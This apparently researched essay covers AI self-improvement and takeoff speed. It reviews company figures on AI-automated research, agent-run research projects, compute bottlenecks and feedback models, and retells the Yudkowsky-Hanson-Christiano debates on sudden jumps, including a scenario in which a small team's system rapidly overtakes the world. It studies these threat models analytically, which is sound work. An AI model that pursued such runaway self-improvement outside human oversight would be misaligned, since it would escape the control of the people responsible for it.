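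Speeding up training code is the part of AI research most like Go. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test the company repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

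These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company published no earlier rate for comparison, so they can't be converted into years ahead of trend. The size of the gain also depends on how much waste the starting code contained. Engineers have presumably already removed much of it from the code for large training runs, and code that reaches half of the hardware's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

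Anthropic also gave a research problem with an exact score to a group of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running code and using tools. The agents had to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

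Choosing the next step in an investigation has no such score, so Anthropic compared models' choices with researchers'. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models for a next step, showing them only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview, about five months later, won 64%. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, 64% does not mean the model has better judgement than a researcher. The rise is more informative, although each figure has a margin of error of about eight points and a Claude judge may favour Claude's suggestions.

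### Two research projects run by agents

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the harder parts in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that predicts from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for GPUs, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

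They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to fix only one bug, in the software that ran the agents. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

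The agents failed at choosing and judging. Both began with sensible hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, then dropped them after tests too small to be conclusive. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The other agent tried several designs for the alarm and, when they failed, concluded that no such design could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Each agent finished with more than half of its credit unspent.

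Automated reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the project, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts as training rewards, much as they use answer keys in mathematics, and a large part of AI research would become easy to check. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

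Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company deliberately limits that model's ability to do AI research, or GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the study. The useless evaluations that models designed for METR also support the study's findings.

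Anthropic disputes how much this matters. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. The change that produced o1 falls somewhere between a major new idea and this routine work. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and much of the later work on it was incremental, but someone still had to decide that applying it to language models justified using a large share of a company's computers.

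### What the companies report about their own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. The company's next target, for March 2028, is a system that could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

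Researchers are nevertheless handing far more work to agents than before. Willison (2026), reading from OpenAI's chart, puts the median researcher's daily use of agents at almost nothing in February and roughly $600 in late August. By the middle of August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Time that agents spend on failed experiments counts as much as time spent on successful ones.

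Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings.

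The pace of research as a whole has risen much less. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how this is compatible with much larger gains on single tasks:

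overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If writing code took half of the time and AI made it eight times faster, research as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company describes as an example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

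The same formula supports part of Yudkowsky's view. If AI did 90% of the work in no time at all, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99% it would go a hundred times as fast. Steady progress in automation could therefore speed up research by larger and larger amounts as the last human tasks disappear. But people could see this coming by tracking the share of work that still needs a person, which is close to what Christiano proposed. Automating the researchers would also not remove the time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

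### Whether computing power limits research

Go programs could practise in a simulator that took little computing to run, but nobody has such a simulator for training a large language model. To find out for certain how a method works at full scale, a company has to train a large model, which takes many chips and a lot of time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If chips already limit how many experiments a company can run, a hundred times as many automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

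Events at OpenAI in August 2026 suggest that such a queue of experiments exists. After the company tightened security around its Astra models, the number of GPUs running reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed GPUs, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" and thinks it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

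People who expect faster progress reply that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Because the scaling laws are smooth, researchers can try a method at several small sizes and extend the curve. Better methods also reduce the computing that experiments need. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on next-word prediction fell about 700-fold, so a test that once needed a frontier-sized budget now costs very little. In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that better software could also make AI dramatically more capable on existing chips. Sceptics often question whether AI could build better chips fast enough, but this route would not require new chips.

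The evidence on small experiments is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimated that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. Over three years that comes to about 3.4-fold and 15.6-fold. A researcher who tested only small models would have seen little of the larger gain. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem:

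ability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is the quality of the methods and T is the computing used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. Nobody thinks the real relationship is this strict, but the closer it is to this, the sooner automated research would stall without more chips. Anthropic's weak-supervision result worked on small models but did not transfer cleanly to large ones, which is a single example of the difficulty.

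Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how well extra labour can replace extra computing, using changes in their relative prices, but the findings were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper version would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Without such data, the smaller gain in overall pace at Anthropic is probably the best evidence that bottlenecks matter, but it does not show whether the main one is computing or human review.

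### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest version, it requires:

r × e × k > 1

- r is how fast training methods improve, divided by how fast research effort grows. Both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
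- k is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when better methods make training 2.7 times as efficient. It is about 6.5.
- e is the proportional gain in research productivity from a model that scores one point higher.

With these values, e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% a point. Suppose that better methods triple the efficiency of training, which adds about seven points. In the past, efficiency tripled each year only because research effort also tripled, so the seven points would have to triple research effort to keep up that pace.

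The best estimate of e is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was uncertain whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported, each point raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, seven points would raise research effort about 1.9-fold, well short of threefold. The estimate is probably too high, because the staff were judging their own productivity. If research as a whole is less than twice as fast, as Anthropic said in August, the same calculation gives less than 4.5% a point.

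However, the estimate is an average over more than a year, and the gain from each point is probably rising, because a model that can finish a task without help is much more useful than one that nearly can. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration a loose first draft and say that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They say they are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better methods.

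We can't settle the question from the speed of progress either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models. Such feedback can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid without it. For example, more chips or more staff could explain the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic.

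An acceleration could also fade after it starts. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, where the easiest fruit is picked first and the rest is harder to reach. Progress could also stop at whatever AI does badly. Suppose training has two equally expensive steps and AI makes one 52 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and almost all of the remaining cost comes from the other step.

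Even a lasting acceleration might not be broad. The loop depends only on abilities that improve AI methods, and many of those are easy to score. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in these narrow abilities than in broad ones in the near term. Software and mathematics could then improve quickly while work that is harder to score improved slowly. But they also describe how a narrow gain could spread. An agent trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples during use, which would help with almost any task.

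## Whether a jump in one domain predicts a jump across many

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated "foom", their word for an AI system improving so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from accumulated knowledge and from specialised parts that many companies build and sell to one another, so no single laboratory could get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that a system's overall design matters more. In 2017, they could test these views against AlphaGo Zero.

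### AlphaGo Zero and centuries of human play

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Go players had built up openings and tactics over centuries and taught them to children. If accumulated knowledge were the main source of ability, a program without it should have struggled, but AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better than its predecessors. The program was also simple, and one laboratory built it without buying parts from a market of specialists.

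He also said that in two years Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any AI having to improve itself. That overstates the change a little, because programs given a four-stone handicap had been beating 9-dan professionals since 2012.

Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but he asked why open domains should be much harder. Human players also knew the complete rules, and they took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He argued that anyone who expects the real world to slow AI down must believe that the world contains facts that even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly, although people pass them on to each other all the time. He wanted people who believe this to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

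DeepMind's main protein-folding network learned in a week and a half from the structures in the Protein Data Bank, which laboratories had spent decades collecting. Yudkowsky seems to be right that a network can absorb existing knowledge quickly. But gathering the facts was the slow part, and a faster learner doesn't shorten that unless it can also run the experiments.

Chess weakens his point about human knowledge. AlphaZero did without that knowledge in chess too, but it was at most a year ahead of a program built with a lot of it. Human knowledge was easy to discard in Go partly because no program had made good use of it.

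Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool of the kind computers have had for decades. Computers sort lists faster than any person, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, predicts better than people do on many tasks. None of these tools led to broad competence. In Hanson's experience, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and most of the work goes into managing the complexity. One more tool is therefore little evidence about whether some final tool will make the rest unnecessary. He judged that average progress across all domains had been slow, and had estimated that human-level breadth might take centuries at past rates.

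One reader objected that DeepMind made AlphaGo Zero by removing parts from a complicated combination, and the program improved. Another found Hanson more convincing but said a long record of AI systems gaining ability without becoming more complex would change their mind.

Much of that record now comes from language models. One basic design can translate, write programs and prove theorems, and much of its improvement came from making it larger. Hanson's figure of centuries now looks far too long. But companies have also added separate training stages, as DeepSeek did for R1, and the software around a model can greatly change its scores. Hanson also expected that no laboratory would pull far ahead of the rest, and this has held so far, judging by how often the leader on Epoch AI's index changes.

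### Christiano's argument from investment

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Christiano took over the case for gradual progress from Hanson. His position is moderate, since he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. By his definition, a takeoff is fast if world output doubles within one year before it has ever doubled within four. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

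Christiano's argument relies on two generalisations about people, and doesn't need Hanson's claim that broad ability takes many tools. The first is that giant jumps are rare, and account for little of the total gain, when many people are working on something and making steady progress. The second is that many people will usually be working on a problem that is worth a lot of money. Go met neither condition, so its jump did not surprise him much. He offered both generalisations as descriptions of what typically happens, and expected them to hold for AI powerful enough to transform the economy.

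He also explained that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. In a small field, nobody pays attention until it takes the lead, but in a large field people notice its promise and spend heavily on it earlier, so observers can see it catching up. Weather forecasting fits this, though the warning lasted less than a year. Keisler's model and FourCastNet were behind ECMWF's physics-based forecasts in early 2022, and Pangu-Weather was ahead by November.

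### Yudkowsky's counterexample from Atari games

In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that contradicted Christiano. EfficientZero, a program from researchers at Tsinghua University, Berkeley and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, learned Atari video games from two hours of play. The researchers built it on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game instead of starting with the rules.

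Two hours is very little by the standards of such programs. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that AlphaZero trained on 21 million games, and that a professional playing five a day would take 11,500 years to reach that number. Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of practice, and it matters most where practice is slow or expensive, as in robotics.

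Ye and colleagues made three changes to MuZero:

1. Predicting the next screen. MuZero trains its model of the game only on rewards, its estimates of future rewards and its choice of moves. These give it little information when practice is short. EfficientZero also compares its internal prediction of the next screen with the description it forms when the real screen arrives, which gives it at least a few hundred numbers to learn from at every step.
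2. Predicting totals. In the table-tennis game Pong, it is hard to say exactly when a player who has stopped moving will lose the point, but easy to see that they will lose it soon. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over the next few moves instead of the reward for each one.
3. Correcting old practice. The program learns partly from stored games that weaker versions of itself played, and these can mislead it because it would now play differently. EfficientZero uses its model of the game to estimate again how those positions would turn out.

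The benchmark, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 moves in each of 26 games. It scores every game on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%:

score = (program − random) / (human − random)

EfficientZero's mean score was 194.3% and its median was 109.0%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human score. The previous best was a mean of about 70% and a median of about 41%. A few games account for much of EfficientZero's mean. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points, the human 30.5 and EfficientZero 414.1, which comes to 1,432%. That one game contributes about 55 of the 194 percentage points. In Alien, the program reached only 8%.

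Yudkowsky said the increase in score was the wrong measure. He wanted to know how much more practice the previous best program would have needed to catch up. Nobody had run that experiment, but the writer Gwern guessed that the most efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much practice, assuming its score rose in proportion to practice. Christiano found fourfold plausible but suspected the real gain was larger.

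*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) describes the earlier trend. It found that sample efficiency on Atari had doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the level of play used as the standard. With DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, as the standard, the doubling time was 11 months. EfficientZero roughly matched DQN's scores with one five-hundredth of the data. It took the record from SPR, which came from a small academic group.

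| Compared with | Gain in efficiency | Months of progress at the earlier rate | Months that passed | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, February 2015 | 500-fold | 99 | 81 | 18 |
| MuZero, November 2019 | 4-fold (guess) | 20 to 36 | 24 | −4 to 12 |
| SPR, July 2020 | 2.8-fold (estimate) | 15 to 26 | 16 | −1 to 10 |

The 2.8-fold figure also uses Gwern's assumption. If the gain over MuZero was tenfold, EfficientZero was between nine months and three years ahead. All these figures mix two sets of games, since Dorner's trend covers 57 games and Atari 100k uses 26 easier ones. Dorner said at the time that the result was somewhat more than he would have expected that year, but not extremely far off the trend. A lead of about a year fits the evidence best, and Christiano could accept a jump of that size.

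Later work supports the result but makes it look less dramatic. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) reports that EfficientZero beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games, compared with 6 for SPR. But EfficientZero's scores average only three training runs per game, against 100 for SPR. BBF, the paper's new program, beat the human in 12 games over 50 runs. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still lists a successor, EfficientZero V2, as the record holder. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses a score that drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results to keep games like Breakout from dominating. On that score, BBF reached 0.84 of human level and its best variant 0.96. Five years after EfficientZero, this newer family was still slightly below the human tester on typical games.

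Two other claims Yudkowsky made have not held up well. He said EfficientZero belonged to the most important line of research for general AI, but the leading general systems of 2026 are language models. He also said DeepMind had worked hard on the problem, but MuZero did not hold the record on Atari 100k even when DeepMind published it, and Christiano saw no sign that the company had optimised it to learn from so little practice. Christiano described EfficientZero as roughly a combination of SPR's way of predicting the game and MuZero's search, and said he would have been surprised if DeepMind had spent a similar effort on the benchmark in 2020 and failed.

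Christiano expects people working directly towards general AI to make progress smooth. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him about an objection he thought Yudkowsky would raise, which was that if DeepMind saw learning games efficiently as a step towards general AI, its neglect of the benchmark would count against this expectation. Christiano answered that learning an Atari game in two hours was not an interesting problem, and that DeepMind might well have agreed.

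Yudkowsky then argued instead that even if EfficientZero jumped only because few people had tried, the research that leads to powerful general AI might be neglected in the same way. Christiano agreed that his own view depends on this not happening. He expected the decisive line of research to have more work behind it than language models had in 2021, and he thought EfficientZero was at least a thousand times more neglected than that research would be.

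### Where a field begins and ends

In the comments on the 2021 transcript, a reader objected that Christiano's predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers flew, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. If a small group made a sudden leap to powerful AI with a new technique, a defender of Christiano could say afterwards that the technique was its own uncrowded field, and the theory would then fit any outcome.

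Christiano answered that the same could be said of solar panels, rockets or semiconductors. He argued that if small groups often leapt ahead of crowded fields, we should see it in the history of those technologies. He agreed that a method few people are working on sometimes overtakes the best existing one on a task people care about, but thought this accounts for a minority of progress. He also thought secret projects could still surprise outsiders, but that the largest such surprises were getting smaller relative to the field as a whole.

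Another reader pointed out that progress looks more sudden in a narrow field than in a broad one, because a broad field averages over its parts. Startups can grow to a billion dollars within a few years, but none has reached a trillion in under a decade. The critic accepted this but replied that some parts matter far more than others. The Manhattan Project might have been a small jump in military technology as a whole, but nuclear weapons had an outsized effect.

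The objection is much weaker if one defines the field, before looking at the result, as everyone who was trying to raise the measure that jumped. By that rule, weather forecasting was a large field when learned models moved about three years ahead, and protein folding had a few hundred researchers. Atari 100k fits poorly with both Christiano's theory and Yudkowsky's, because few people worked on it, yet the lead was only about a year. Part of the reason is that efficiency had been doubling about once a year, so even a large gain equalled only a year or two of earlier progress. General language models are also improving quickly, so a lead of many years is harder to achieve.

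The critic also suggested that Christiano might have cause and effect backwards. A field that offers many small, profitable improvements can employ a lot of people, while most people stay away from a field that offers only a few large discoveries because they can't contribute. A crowd would then be a sign of smooth progress rather than its cause, and hiring more AI researchers wouldn't make the next discovery any smaller. The cases in this report don't show which explanation is right, since nobody assigned researchers to fields at random.

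The critic guessed that a new idea usually changes the speed of progress without causing an immediate jump, because the first version is often only slightly better than what already exists. Epoch AI's index roughly followed this pattern after o1, rising faster and continuing at that pace.

### A new method from a small group

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the decisive work on general AI could come from a small field. His 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* revisits a scenario that Yudkowsky and others used to discuss, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months. Byrnes still takes the scenario seriously because he expects general AI to come from a method nobody has invented yet. He calls the method "brain-like", meaning it would share key ingredients with human intelligence,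 whether researchers copied them from the brain or found them independently.

If he is right, companies' spending on language models doesn't make progress towards general AI smooth, because it goes to the wrong method. The few people working on the right method would be like Go programmers before 2014, who could get chips and tools from a large neighbouring field.

Byrnes anticipated Christiano's reply that somebody would already have found such a method if it existed. He conceded that very profitable technologies seldom see sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he listed exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the unusually shaped "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but neither product had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for the next improvement. EfficientZero is a closer comparison because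 a small team developed it with a few GPUs. In 2021 one commenter predicted that the expected wait for general AI would shrink sharply once researchers turned from language models to systems like it. That hasn't happened with EfficientZero's line of work, though Byrnes isn't committed to that approach.

Another reader doubted that the new method could keep running on few resources. A learning system has to test what it has learned, and tests in the real world need equipment, money and permission, which other people would notice. Byrnes answered with the example of an AI that starts out knowing nothing about cryptocurrency and, after 24 hours of reading and running code, understands it better than any expert. This is plausible because the texts already exist and testing code takes few resources. His other example, an AI that runs hundreds of thousands of laboratory experiments at once, would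 be much harder to hide.

Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano) proposed using AI revenue as evidence about how fast a takeoff will be. He considered how much AI might earn each year before a fast takeoff, from $10 million, for ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just short of what he expects it to earn before a slow one. He guessed that large general models would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and were on track for $10 billion within two or three years. If someone who expected a fast takeoff had spread their probability evenly over the six factors of ten from $10 million to $10 trillion, revenue of $1 billion without a takeoff would rule out a third of the range, $10 billion would rule out half, and each further tenfold rise would rule out another sixth. Such revenue is strong evidence against the view that language models would suddenly become powerful while still earning little.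 It is much weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because a method that hasn't been invented can't earn anything yet.

### One skill or forty at once

Both sides can agree on how jumps in individual skills affect a broad measure. Suppose an index averages 100 skills, each scored from 0 to 100, and normally rises 2 points a year. If one skill jumps by 50 points, the index gains an extra 0.5 points, which puts it three months ahead of trend. If a single method lifts 40 skills by 50 points each, the index gains an extra 20 points, which puts it ten years ahead.

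ARC-AGI-3 resembles the first case, because its best score soared while Epoch AI's index stayed close to its trend.

Independent jumps almost never add up to a broad one. If each of the 100 skills has a 2% chance of jumping each year, about two will jump in a typical year, and ten or more will jump in the same year about once in 30,000 years. Yudkowsky's position therefore depends on a shared cause, and Hanson's and Christiano's arguments are reasons to doubt that such a cause will arrive suddenly.

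We can't tell from the number of past jumps in single skills, such as Go and protein folding, whether such a cause exists. In a second imagined world, each skill has a 1.6% chance per year of jumping for its own reasons, and there is also a 1% chance per year of a general method that makes 40 randomly chosen skills jump. Each skill still has about a 2% chance of jumping in a given year, and most years look the same as in the first world. But about once a century, the index moves ahead by ten years' progress at once.

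The timing of the gains also matters. Suppose the general method reaches the 40 skills at a rate of four a year instead of all at once. The index then rises 4 points a year for ten years instead of 2, which doubles its trend without producing a jump. Deep learning has mostly spread this way, because each domain first needed its own data and a team willing to try. It transformed Go in 2016, protein folding in 2020 and weather forecasting in 2022. A language model can shorten the delay, since one training run changes its performance on many tasks, but R1-Zero's poor writing shows that even then the gains are not automatic.

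Human evolution is the most common example of a shared cause. Humans are closely related to chimpanzees but can do things in hundreds of areas that chimpanzees can't. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and that the same brains could later build nuclear plants. He thought that if a small change in design had produced such broad ability once, a small change in AI might do so again.

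AI Impacts replied that evolution did not select for most of what humans now do well, and that a chimpanzee-sized brain might have done many of those things moderately well if it had. It also suspected that much of human success comes from language and shared inventions rather than from better individual minds. Christiano similarly argued that because AI developers aim directly at usefulness, a design that could do everything should first appear in a version that does many things badly. Yudkowsky answered that evolution still shows that designs exist in which one change opens up many domains. The chimpanzee comparison makes a shared cause more plausible, but it is weak evidence about how much warning AI researchers would get.

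A job can also go from impossible to possible while each skill it needs improves smoothly. Suppose a job needs ten skills and a system is only as useful as its weakest one. If nine skills stand at 90 and the tenth at 30, raising the tenth to 90 lifts the average from 84 to 90, but it lifts usefulness from 30 to 90. By then the system may be far better than people at some of the other nine. For example, AI Impacts suggests that by the time a self-driving car is safe enough for every road, it could be much better than a human at noticing bicycles. The group replies that a person can usually supply the missing skill in the meantime, with some loss of efficiency, so employers would get part of the benefit earlier. That works less well for jobs in which a human can't step in quickly.

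### Problems chosen to suit the method

Even a long list of DeepMind's successes would not show that the four properties cause jumps, because DeepMind chooses which problems to work on. Hassabis has listed what he looks for: a huge space to search, a clear objective, and plenty of data or a good simulator. If the company works only on problems like that, all its successes will have those features whether or not the features matter.

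Suppose 20 of 100 open problems meet the criteria, and a laboratory tries ten of those 20 and makes a sudden advance on four. All four successes will meet the criteria whether the criteria are essential or the other 80 problems would have produced sudden advances just as often, because nobody tried the other 80. The result is equally likely on both hypotheses, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. A laboratory willing to take on messier problems might even have found more jumps.

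Comparisons among problems that meet the criteria are more useful. Go and chess both had exact results and perfect simulators, and DeepMind used nearly the same method on both, yet the lead was about ten years in Go and at most a year in chess. The difference suggests that earlier work matters, and it can't come from DeepMind's choice of problems, because DeepMind chose both. Weather forecasting points the other way, because learned models moved ahead there even though the field was large and well funded.

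People cite Go and protein folding in these debates because progress in them was sudden, and they rarely discuss the many measures that stayed on trend. If ten domains each have an independent 10% chance of a jump, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will jump. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky cited such events without counting ordinary results as evidence for the other side.

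Yudkowsky and Christiano's scoring system in bits shows how much ordinary results should count. If Yudkowsky gives each domain a 20% chance of a jump and Christiano gives it 10%, a jump earns Yudkowsky one bit. A domain that stays on trend earns Christiano log₂(0.9 / 0.8), or about 0.17 bits, so about six ordinary domains cancel one jump. AI Impacts likewise thought that a single jump among many fronts should hardly raise expectations of more. Using Go as evidence of further jumps therefore requires a list of domains drawn up before their outcomes were known. Christiano repeatedly offered to make predictions in advance, and the Mathematical Olympiad bet was one of the few he and Yudkowsky agreed on.
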